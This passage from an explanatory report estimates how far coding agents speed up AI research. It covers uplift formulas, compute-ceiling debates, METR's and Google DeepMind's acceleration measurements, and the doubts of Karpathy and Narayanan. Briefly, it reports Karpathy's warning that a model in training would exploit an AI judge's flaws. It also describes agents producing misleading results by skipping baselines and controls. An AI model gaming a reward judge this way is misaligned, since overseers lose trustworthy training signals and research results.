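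Kwa argues that if a researcher willingly spends an hour getting an agent to write code that would take 25 hours by hand, the code should be worth at least an hour of ordinary work, even if it is trivial. This assumes that people spend their time wisely, but they may write code because it is fun, convenient or company policy. Developers in METR's first trial thought AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down, so they probably couldn't judge well when to use it. Kwa expects this problem to grow as agents become more useful.

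The simple calculation assumes that AI helps only with code. If AI also makes the other work 1.3 times as productive, the uplift rises from 2.83 to 3.22.

Kwa's central estimate for coding agents alone is about 2.5, but others at METR disagree. Nate Rush accepts that an uplift of 2 is plausible but objects to inferring so much from a single measure. Rush suggests that AI's code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value. That would leave only about 2.5 times as much useful code, for which the simple formula gives an uplift of 1.6. Ryan Greenblatt had made a similar, low-confidence guess in April 2026, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, of about 1.55 for all staff and 1.75 for research engineering. The eightfold increase in code could therefore mean anything from a moderate uplift to a very large one.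 Anthropic could narrow the range by measuring how wordy its code is and how its staff divide their time.

### Adding compute

Faster researchers still have to share the same chips. Greenblatt estimates the combined effect on algorithmic progress, meaning better methods for training and running models, with another Cobb-Douglas formula:

rate of algorithmic progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labour here means how fast the whole staff works, and compute means the computing power available for experiments. Doubling both doubles the rate of progress, but doubling only staff speed raises it by 46%. Kwa uses these weights to convert a researcher uplift of 2.83 into a research speedup of 1.77. A lab would need an uplift of about 3.5 to reach a research speedup of 2.

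Greenblatt's own calculation also includes an estimate that only about two thirds of AI progress comes from algorithms and the rest from larger training runs, which faster researchers don't affect. With this included, an uplift of 2.83 makes overall AI progress about 1.5 times as fast, and doubling its speed takes an uplift of about 5.3.

The weights are uncertain too. Greenblatt thinks the labour weight could somewhat plausibly be as low as 0.3 or as high as 0.7. The table shows how much difference that makes.

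| Weight on labour | Algorithmic progress with an uplift of 2.83 | Overall AI progress with an uplift of 2.83 | Uplift needed to double algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 times as fast | 1.2 times as fast | 10.1 |
| 0.55 | 1.8 times as fast | 1.5 times as fast | 3.5 |
| 0.7 | 2.1 times as fast | 1.7 times as fast | 2.7 |

Others think labour contributes less to progress. According to Redwood Research, the AI Futures Project's model implies that a lab would need an uplift of about 8 to double overall progress. Anthropic has written that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it observes. If Anthropic meant ten times the fourfold gain its staff reported, the required uplift would be 40, which Greenblatt finds very hard to believe. Anthropic hasn't published the model behind its figure.

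Research inputs can grow quickly even when the speedup from AI is modest. Kwa estimates that labs' compute is tripling every year. Under Greenblatt's weights, that multiplies research effort by about 1.6 a year without help from AI. If compute grew eightfold in two years while researcher uplift reached 3.5, research effort would be about five times as large. Progress would speed up by less than that if new ideas became harder to find.

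The research speedup also affects when a lab could fully automate coding, because faster research produces better coding agents sooner. When the AI Futures Project revised its model in December 2025, its forecasts for full coding automation became about three to five years later, in significant part because it expected less speedup before that point.

### The case for a compute ceiling

A Cobb-Douglas formula lets research speed up without limit as labour grows, even if a lab never buys another chip. Many sceptics reject this. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) disagrees with them but states their argument clearly: "You need to actually run the experiments to know what works." They argue that once a lab uses its chips as well as it can, more researchers won't help, however clever they are.

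Economists would describe this with the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, which differs from the elasticity between code and other work in Kwa's model. If the elasticity between labour and compute is below 1, adding labour alone can speed up progress only to a limit. Epoch AI cited an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. Forethought calculates that the same value in AI research, with equal weights on labour and compute, would limit progress to about six times its present speed, even with an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers.

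At today's uplift, such a ceiling would make little difference. The table uses Forethought's formula to compare research speedups with and without it.

| Researcher uplift | Speedup with no ceiling (elasticity of 1) | Speedup with a ceiling (elasticity of about 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.83 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 30 | 5.5 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 4.9 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 5.7 |

The dispute is mainly about what would happen after a lab automated its research staff. A lab whose engineers use coding agents is near the top of the table, where the weights matter more than the elasticity.

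In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) go further than most sceptics and assume that algorithmic progress depends only on experimental compute. Taken literally, that would mean coding agents don't speed up research at all. They chose this assumption mainly because it is plausible and simplifies their model, so it isn't evidence that labour doesn't matter.

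### Replies to the ceiling argument

Forethought doubts that figures from manufacturing apply to AI research. Economists usually estimate the elasticity from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two, whereas automated research could make it thousands of times higher. Over longer periods they tend to find higher elasticities, possibly because firms find new ways to use whatever they have plenty of. The estimates also cover only additional workers, not smarter or faster ones. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers about what would happen if everyone at a lab were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median guess was that progress would be six times as fast.

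Labs can also make better use of their chips by running smaller experiments, stopping unpromising ones early and improving the code that runs them. If a lab's algorithms become twice as efficient, it can train twice as many models of a given ability on the same hardware. Forethought therefore thinks a ceiling below ten times the present speed of research is implausible, and that any ceiling is probably above 30 times.

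A sceptic can answer that small experiments aren't enough, because a method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. Anthropic's weak-to-strong project is an example, although it tested only one method at large scale. Henry Josephson, who manages research at the University of Chicago's XLab, reports more general support from a study by his team. It found that the algorithmic improvements that raise capabilities most at large scale tend to take the most compute to find and validate. On this view, a lab is limited by the number of experiments it can run at close to the size of its largest models, and more efficient algorithms don't increase that number if the largest models keep growing.

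Forethought replies that the number of such experiments has fallen over the past decade, because the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. If these experiments were the main limit, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and it hasn't. But labs were hiring quickly over the same period, which could have made up for fewer large experiments.

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine a lab with the same total compute as today's labs but fewer researchers and much less time. They argue that anyone who expects this lab to make much less progress should also expect a lab with a vast number of very fast automated researchers to make much more, since it would be a strange coincidence if extra labour stopped helping at exactly the level labs have now. The comparison makes a very low ceiling on the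 speedup from extra labour hard to defend, but it doesn't rule one out, because the slow lab would have chips idle for lack of code, while today's researchers already complain that they don't have enough chips.

### What labs' spending shows

The most direct attempt to measure the elasticity is *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), which uses data on the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If compute and researchers are good substitutes, the labs should have responded by buying much more compute per employee.

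The first estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 2.58. At that value, a lab would use about six times as much compute per employee if wages doubled relative to the price of compute. Labour and compute would be such good substitutes that a fixed supply of compute would not limit how much additional labour could speed up research.

Whitfill and Wu then allowed for the growing size of frontier models. Chips became cheaper, but the price of an experiment close to the size of the largest models rose, and did so faster than wages. Labs kept paying for such experiments, which suggests that they couldn't use more staff instead. The second estimate of the elasticity is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements.

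The same data therefore support both sides, depending on whether researchers need compute in general or experiments near the frontier. There are also only 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most labs' research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption matters most for the second estimate, because it forces the number of frontier-sized experiments to be constant. Epoch AI has since estimated that experiments took up about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. The categories may differ, but the two sources disagree about whether research or training used more compute.

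Whitfill and Wu also contributed to a later review that calls their results inconclusive. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) suggest that labs could settle the question by randomly assigning teams different amounts of labour and compute. That would be expensive, so they also propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

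### Whether the gains feed on themselves

AI that speeds up research leads to better AI, which speeds up research further. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong this loop would have to be to keep accelerating progress without more people or chips. They measure capabilities with Epoch AI's index, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7. By their rough calculation, each additional point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%.

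The gain so far appears to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI. If AI now makes researchers 4 times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported, productivity has risen by about 9% per point. Kwa's estimate of 2.5 times implies about 6% per point. Both figures are high estimates, because they count only labour, and research also depends on compute.

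An average over 16 points could hide a faster recent rise. If uplift was only 1.5 after the first ten points and then rose to 4 over the last six, the recent gain would be about 18% per point, which is above the threshold before allowing for compute. Cunningham and colleagues think the return is rising and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

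## Measurements of the pace of research inside AI labs

Formulas like Kwa's and Greenblatt's estimate how fast a lab should progress, given the work its people and agents do. A lab can also check directly whether its models are improving faster than they used to. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that its AI research had not sped up significantly. A month later METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused most of the change. Both studies tracked progress with an index that combines many benchmarks, a method that is better at detecting an acceleration than at identifying its cause.

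### One scale for many benchmarks

A single benchmark rarely lasts long enough to show whether progress is speeding up. Models fail nearly all of it at first, and a few years later they pass nearly all of it. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index gets around this by giving every model a capability score and every benchmark a difficulty, and choosing the values that best fit all the known results. In simplified form:

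expected benchmark score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Analysts can then compare two models that have no benchmark in common, as long as other models have scores on both models' benchmarks.

The table shows what the formula predicts for two models, with *a* set at 0.1 for illustration.

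| Benchmark difficulty | Model with capability 150 | Model with capability 160 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 98% | 99% | 1 point |
| 130 | 88% | 95% | 7 points |
| 150 | 50% | 73% | 23 points |

The easiest benchmark hardly separates the two models, and a few faulty questions could hide the difference. An index therefore needs benchmarks near the limit of what the newest models can do, and these are scarce. In April 2026 Anthropic applied its own version of the index to Claude Mythos Preview. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for the model, which made its score less certain, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an unofficial summary of what the model's system card (the developer's published document on a model's abilities and risks) says about the index.

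Older scores are uncertain too. Epoch AI gives the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 134.3, with a range from about 130 to 139. That range equals about seven months of progress at the rate Anthropic's models were improving then.

The index's units also depend partly on the formula. An increase from 150 to 160 may not mean the same gain in ability as one from 130 to 140, so a trend that is straight on this scale might curve on another scale that fits the test results about as well.

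### Looking for a bend

To test for an acceleration, an analyst plots the models' scores against their release dates, chooses a date when the pace may have changed, and fits one line before it and another after it:

acceleration = points per year after the break ÷ points per year before it

In April, Anthropic tried three different breaks and got very different answers.

| Break placed at | Points per year before | Points per year after | Acceleration |
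|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The highest figure depends on very few models, since Anthropic released Mythos Preview only two months after Opus 4.6. The blog post *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* puts the two models' scores at about 153 and 161, based on Anthropic's graph. Eight points in two months is about 48 points a year, which would be an acceleration of about 3. A gain of 11 points would give Anthropic's figure, but that three-point difference is smaller than the likely error in a single model's score.

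A bent line always fits past data at least as well as a straight one, because it has more adjustable parameters. To account for this, Epoch AI fitted several kinds of curve to part of the data for each of four measures of AI capability and checked which best predicted the rest. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of them, including its own index and METR's time horizon.

That acceleration seems to have come from reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI released the first of them in September 2024, before agents could do much of a lab's coding. So a real and large acceleration can happen without AI having sped up the research.

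### Finding the cause

A lab's models may start improving faster because the lab has more chips or staff, because someone has found a better training method, or because AI is helping with the research. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considers three possible causes of a recent acceleration: a larger model, more training on agentic tasks, and researchers getting help from AI. These causes can overlap, since agents might have built some of the environments for the extra training.

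Growth in an input such as compute is a plausible cause of a bend only if that growth sped up too. If a lab's compute tripled every year both before and after the bend, something else must have changed, because the same growth had previously produced the slower pace. Analysts can check whether compute growth sped up because a lab knows how many chips it used and when.

Nobody has comparable records of how much AI helped. Its use grew gradually, alongside compute, staff and other factors. An analyst can subtract the effects of compute and staff and attribute the rest to AI, but the rest would also include the effect of any good ideas people had that year.

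A straight trend line is also ambiguous. If new ideas are getting harder to find, progress should slow unless a lab keeps putting more into research. AI may be supplying part of that increase, in which case progress would have slowed without AI.

### Google DeepMind's steady trend

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the risks of automating AI research. Its first finding is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". End-to-end acceleration would mean that the whole process of producing a better model had sped up, not just one step such as coding.

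The main evidence is an internal capability index that covers 123 models and 92 benchmarks. The index had risen at a steady rate. Argon, the model Google was releasing, scored above the trend, and Google credited this to more compute and organizational investment.

One model above the trend line isn't enough to show whether the trend has changed. Suppose a lab's models gain 15 points a year and the latest one is 5 points above the line, or four months ahead of schedule. A model released a year later should still be about 5 points above the old line if the lab got a one-off boost from an unusually large training run, but about 10 points above it if the lab's pace has risen by a third. Google's explanation is reasonable, but it will take more models to confirm it.

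Shortly before the finding, the share of Google's code changes with about 75% AI involvement rose from 44% in April to 91% in September, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Research takes months to reach a finished model, so much of the work behind Argon probably dates from before agents were this widely used. The index is therefore better evidence about research in early 2026 than about research under way when Google published the report.

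Google was assessing itself, and the result mattered for its safety framework, which sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could do severe harm without stronger safeguards. One level concerns automating AI research, and another concerns accelerating it. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, notes that Argon's model card lists both as not reached. That conclusion would have been harder to defend if Google had found that its research was speeding up.

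### Kavukcuoglu's statement

On 29 November the Financial Times published an interview with Koray Kavukcuoglu, who has led Google DeepMind since August. He described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's recent gains and faster releases. Google launched four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November.

According to 羅 (2026), in *DeepMind主管 AI已助自身改良*, Kavukcuoglu's use of "recursive self-improvement" covers AI that helps write code, design experiments or analyse test results for the next model. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs on its own and that he said Google would keep people overseeing it.

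His statement and the October finding can both be true. Google's report compares the lab's recent pace with its earlier pace, while his statement that AI is a major factor compares the lab's progress with what it would have been without AI. If AI does a third of the work on a model that improves by the usual amount, it has contributed a lot to the gain, even though the lab is progressing no faster than before.

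A lab that uses AI to tune and test several versions of a model can launch four versions in five weeks without raising its best score any faster. The interview also came after three launches that an October report on Argon could not have covered.

The two accounts are hardest to reconcile on why the models improved. Google attributed Argon's above-trend score to compute and investment, whereas Kavukcuoglu credited self-improvement with much of the recent gain in capability. The investment may have included better AI tools for researchers, or Kavukcuoglu, as an executive with new models to sell, may have been less careful in the interview than Google was in its safety report. The published accounts of the interview include no figures from him, so the report is the better evidence about pace.

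### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had much more access to Anthropic than outsiders usually get to an AI lab. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free.

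METR saw performance data for unreleased models but could not freely use those models or Anthropic's internal systems (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, still consider the findings significant because most information about AI and its risks comes from the companies developing it.

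Using Anthropic's version of the capability index, METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

METR's overall conclusion, that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast, also draws on its other evidence. METR calls the estimate highly uncertain and would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes the judgement to most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment, so some may not have agreed.

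The estimate of 1.9 is close to the 2.00 that Anthropic got in April by placing the break at Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it released at the end of September 2025. The bend was still there after another six months of models, so it was not just a product of one unusually good model. The pace of 67.4 points a year evidently didn't last. If it had, it would have added about 34 points by October, more than two years of progress at the earlier rate.

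When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case the 1.9 figure could be the better guide to its progress.

A trend that combines several companies can also speed up when none of them has changed pace. Todd gives the example of AI companies' revenue, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, and the total sped up largely because Anthropic had become a bigger part of it. Capability trends could shift in a similar way if a fast-improving lab takes the lead, so the trend across all developers doesn't show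 how much any one lab accelerated.

The index is also limited to well-specified tasks. Anthropic could be improving its models twice as fast on these tasks but much more slowly at designing useful evaluations, which METR's staff found models did badly. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmarks may not reflect how much AI research has really been automated. They also want labs to track whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety work, and whether people can still oversee the research as it gets faster.

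### The 80% attributed to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this guess substantially uncertain. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR cited no decisive evidence about the cause.

METR also thinks that factors other than AI played a larger part in late 2025, when the trend steepened. In April, Anthropic likewise attributed the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview to human work. If METR is right, people started the acceleration and AI has since become the main reason it continues. The index can't confirm this, because a steady rise in scores over the year looks the same whatever causes it. The 80% figure must therefore rest on METR's interviews, its data on AI use and other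 internal evidence.

If scores are rising 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. By Greenblatt's formula for overall AI progress, that would require a researcher uplift of about 3.7. This is close to the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in March and well above Kwa's estimate of 2.5. The comparison is rough, because the index and the formula don't measure quite the same thing, and AI was already helping somewhat during the earlier period. But it suggests that AI helps researchers more than Kwa thought, or that METR's figure for the acceleration, or for AI's share of it, is too high. AI may also have become more useful since July, when Kwa made his estimate.

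Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence. It also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some of the redacted material was hard to describe without revealing it.

The redacted evidence probably doesn't contain a clear answer. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained very unsure about it. The redactions still prevent outsiders from weighing those interpretations themselves.

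METR saw no clear obstacle to the pace rising further in the coming year, though this is not a forecast that it will. METR's view fits Forethought's calculations, in which even a firm limit on compute makes little difference until researchers are far more productive than they are now.

### Anthropic's doubling threshold

Anthropic watches for a sustained doubling of its rate of progress caused by AI. A single outstanding model wouldn't count, because the doubling has to last, and neither would an acceleration from buying more chips, because AI has to cause it. AI doesn't have to work alone, so a lab could cross this threshold with every engineer still employed, and this may well happen before an Automated Coder exists.

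In April, the slopes for Mythos Preview were close to or more than double the earlier slope, wherever Anthropic placed the break. Anthropic did not count this as crossing the threshold because it attributed the gains it could explain to people. It had also written that a doubling would require roughly ten times the uplift it was seeing.

The staff surveys behind Anthropic's view of the uplift had already drawn criticism. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR criticized the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. It also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before it could fully automate it. Redwood Research had asked Anthropic to publish a precisely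 defined estimate of how much AI speeds up its staff, along with the reasoning, even if partly redacted.

By August Anthropic's position had changed a good deal. It said in its public risk report that AI had sped research up significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version, which METR read, was less definite. In it, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above 2 plausible. Using numbers from that version, METR found that one of Anthropic's main indicators pointed to a speedup of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

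The evidence is not precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's estimate has a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If AI caused 80% of the increase, the part due to AI would be between 1.4 and 2.4. The central figure of 1.7 is below the threshold, but the threshold is within that range.

The April and August statements are also hard to reconcile. If researchers in April needed ten times as much uplift to double progress, a central estimate just below 2 in August would mean that AI had become far more useful in four months. Anthropic's staff did use newer models over the summer, but more likely the company changed how it converts uplift into progress, or its first conversion was wrong.

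In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as its main assessment, METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. But METR thinks those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Why Google's and METR's findings differ

Google and Anthropic may be progressing at different rates, and Anthropic's staff could be getting more from their agents. But the two companies measure AI's contribution differently, and people were still closely involved at both.

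The choice of models and benchmarks could explain much of the gap. Adding other developers' models alone lowered METR's estimate from 1.9 to 1.4, and Google's index covers 123 models, which may well include many from other companies. A different mix of benchmarks would also change the slopes, particularly if one index has more tests that the newest models still do poorly on.

The comparison periods also matter. METR looked for a change in October 2025 and compared the year since then with the 19 months before. A modest acceleration over the past year, measured against a longer trend, might appear only as one or two models slightly above the trend line. Argon was above Google's trend line.

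The findings may also differ less than they seem to. Google could have seen an acceleration of 1.2 or 1.3 and not considered it significant, while METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 at Anthropic. Finding out whether the labs differ would require applying the same index and break date to both, and repeating the analysis as new models come out. Finding out whether AI caused any difference would require internal records from both labs, and so far METR has published an assessment of this kind only for Anthropic.

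## Expert arguments that research engineering needs more than coding

Even at Anthropic, where models were improving about twice as fast as before, people still chose the goals and supervised the work. Sceptics expect AI to need this human direction for longer than coding scores suggest. They argue that research engineering requires not only coding but also taste, the ability to interpret vague requests, unwritten knowledge, reliability and careful checking. Two of the best-known sceptics are Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University. Karpathy has changed his mind considerably since autumn 2025, much more than Narayanan has.

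### Karpathy before and after December 2025

Karpathy spent a little over a month building nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code that cover every step of making a simple version of ChatGPT. In October 2025 he told Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that coding agents were "not net useful" for most of it. For example, nanochat trains a model on eight chips, which have to combine their results at each step. Programmers usually use a standard component for this, but Karpathy had written his own routine, and the agents kept trying to replace it with the standard one. They did better at routine code and at translating one part into a language he knew less well, because he could check the translation against a working version and tests.

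Karpathy concluded that agents were weak at writing code nobody had written before. He gave this as a reason for his long timelines, since AI researchers need that kind of code. He thought agents were about a decade away from being able to stand in for an employee or an intern. This is a higher bar than automating research engineering, because it includes learning on the job and operating a computer as a person does. In *AI 2027, 6 Months Later* (2025), FutureSearch called his view a better counterargument for experts than its own, although FutureSearch had expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as other forecasters did.

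Karpathy's way of working changed completely within two months. *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn’t written a line of code in months* (Ma, 2026) reports that he went from writing 80% of his code himself to delegating 80% of it in December, and that by March he had practically stopped typing code. The software developer Simon Willison puts the turning point at about the same time, calling it "the November inflection point" in *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny’s Podcast* (Willison, 2026).

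Andrej Karpathy joined Anthropic's pretraining team in May, where he is helping to start a group that uses Claude to speed up pretraining research (Axios, *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic*, 2026). Two months earlier, he had said that people inside the labs feel pressure about what they can say, so his statements since joining may be less independent. He had also said that outsiders' judgement drifts because they can't see what the labs are working on.

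His change of mind is mainly about writing code. He still finds agents unreliable and poor at anything that is hard to measure.

### Research taste

If an agent can code any experiment in minutes, a lab's progress depends more on choosing the right experiments. Karpathy saw this in early 2026, when he set up several agents as a small research organization. Rhodes reports in *Karpathy's multi-agent research org experiment* that the agents implemented ideas well, but their own ideas were bad. The agents skipped strong baselines, didn't properly test which parts of a method mattered, and didn't control for running time. Failing to control for running time can produce false discoveries, because a model that trains for longer usually gets better whatever else has changed. GPT-5.6 Sol's result in InnovationEval shrank by more than half, partly because Epoch AI corrected for training time.

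Anthropic agrees that people still have better taste, but argues that most progress requires little of it. Breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. In between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Anthropic thinks Claude now excels at this kind of work.

Karpathy gave some support to this view while he was still a sceptic. A few years ago he rebuilt an image-recognition network from 1989 and halved its error by applying better methods from the following 33 years. To improve it further, he needed ten times as much data and longer training. He told Patel that data, hardware, software and algorithms had all contributed about equally, and that he expected this to continue.

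Karpathy's "autoresearch" experiment of March 2026 is an example of automating such small gains. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that an agent spent two days changing the code that trains a small language model. It ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped. Together they cut the training time of a somewhat larger model by 11%. Critics said this was little more than AutoML, an older family of methods that automatically search for good model designs and settings. Karpathy replied that those methods were far weaker because his agent could write any code and learn from earlier experiments.

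The agent ran an experiment about every four minutes. If each had taken a week, 700 in a row would have taken more than 13 years. Taste therefore matters a great deal when a lab can't try almost everything, and little otherwise. Karpathy proposes having many agents tune small models and testing only the most promising ideas at larger scales, which works only if results on small models also hold for larger ones.

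InnovationEval's results count against Anthropic's argument. SDPO, the method that agents had to match, is much closer to an ordinary improvement than to an invention like the Transformer, yet even models with prior knowledge of the method failed to match its performance. Agents therefore do not yet excel at some incremental work.

### Whether AI can learn taste

Anthropic also suggests that taste "might be just another AI capability" that models fail at for a while and then master, like explaining why a joke is funny. Karpathy uses jokes to make the opposite point. In an interview transcribed by Versolexis, he said that models can now work for hours on a programming task, but when he asks for a joke he still gets the one they told three or four years ago. Both may be right, because an explanation is easier to grade than a joke. Choosing a research project seems more like telling a joke,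 since there is no known answer to grade the choice against.

Karpathy's account of reinforcement learning explains why this matters. A model might make a hundred attempts at a mathematics problem and get three right. Training then makes every step in those three attempts more likely, including any wrong ones. He calls this "sucking supervision through a straw" because a long attempt yields only one score. Labs can tolerate the waste when each attempt uses little compute. But a hundred attempts at an experiment that runs on a thousand chips for a week would use 16.8 million chip-hours and still yield only a hundred scores.

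A lab could have another AI judge each decision along the way. Karpathy warned that the model in training would find and exploit the judge's flaws, so this might work for 10 or 20 rounds of training but not for 1,000.

He doesn't think the problem is permanent. MindStudio reports that he has since said almost everything can eventually be made verifiable, though some things will be harder than others. Labs could also train models on their records of what researchers tried and how it turned out. Anthropic's next-step test uses such records, and the rise in its models' scores suggests that at least some research judgement improves along with other abilities.

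Narayanan is more doubtful. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), the text of a conference keynote, he argues that people understand a problem better as they work on it, so they can sleep on it and do better the next day. He thinks current models can't do this, though he presents his ideas about creativity as hypotheses that still need testing.

A lab could have an Automated Coder with poor research taste, because its researchers would still choose the projects. So a lack of taste is a better reason to expect a modest research speedup than to expect full coding automation to come late. The exception is the judgement that engineering requires, such as deciding whether a bad result means the idea is wrong or the code has a bug.

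### Vague and changing goals

Narayanan divides software work into three layers: deciding what to build, coding and debugging it, and delivering it, which includes testing, maintenance and understanding the code well enough to answer for it. He estimates that coding and debugging were only about a third of the work to begin with. If so, by Amdahl's law, making them instant would make an engineer at most 1.5 times as fast. He adds that the other two layers are arguably growing.

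His estimate is for software in general, where engineers may spend weeks finding out what customers want. A research engineer's customer is often a colleague, but the colleague's goal may be no clearer. Suppose a researcher asks for a version of a model that uses less memory. The engineer delivers one that passes every test but gives worse answers to long questions, and the researcher realizes that the quality of those answers matters more than saving memory. An engineer who knew the project well might have asked about long questions at the start.

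Karpathy said in March 2026 that models still have trouble inferring what he has in mind and asking clarifying questions when they should. He blames the way labs train them, since labs can easily reward a model for writing code that passes tests but have difficulty rewarding it for asking a good question.

Anthropic answers that Claude can now take an underspecified problem and work out how to solve it, so people have to supply the goal but not the method. The best evidence is Claude's 76% success rate on the company's most open-ended tasks. But in those sessions, an engineer had already decided that the problem was worth solving and suitable for Claude.

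Vague goals may also protect engineers' jobs less than researchers' jobs. If researchers can explain what they want directly to agents, and change their minds halfway through, a lab may not need an engineer in between. At a conference for startup founders in spring 2026, Karpathy described himself as the bottleneck. According to Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, he said the hard part was increasingly knowing what to build, why it was worth doing and how to direct his agents.

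### Knowledge that nobody writes down

During a training run, engineers watch the model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors. A sudden jump in loss may settle by itself or be the first sign that the run is about to fail. Engineers learn to tell the difference mostly by watching many runs. One of Owen's interviewees made a similar point about work on large clusters.

Karpathy noticed a similar gap in his own code. Programmers build a project in pieces rather than from top to bottom, he told Patel, and the finished version of nanochat doesn't show the order in which he wrote them. Someone rebuilding it wouldn't know where to start, and a model that learns mostly from finished code has the same problem.

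Labs can do a lot about this because they own the records. When an engineer diagnoses a failing run with an agent's help, the session log records what they checked and what fixed the problem. Models can also learn from internal documents, as GPT-5.6 Sol did about OpenAI's hardware. Falling attendance at OpenAI's office hours suggests agents already supply some of the advice researchers used to get from experienced colleagues.

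Experience can also mislead people. Karpathy had trained models for two decades and thought his small one was well tuned, but in a single night the autoresearch agent found settings he had overlooked. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research* reports that he now thinks researchers at the major labs trust their intuition too much, and that he wants them removed from the process wherever success can be measured objectively. But the agent made up for its lack of experience with hundreds of quick trials, which it couldn't do if each trial occupied thousands of chips for weeks.

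Unwritten knowledge probably delays automation less than the other problems, since labs can write more of it down. But people could lose it in the meantime. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks "and I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". If engineers stop doing the work themselves, fewer of them will know what to do when an agent gets stuck.

### Reliability on long runs

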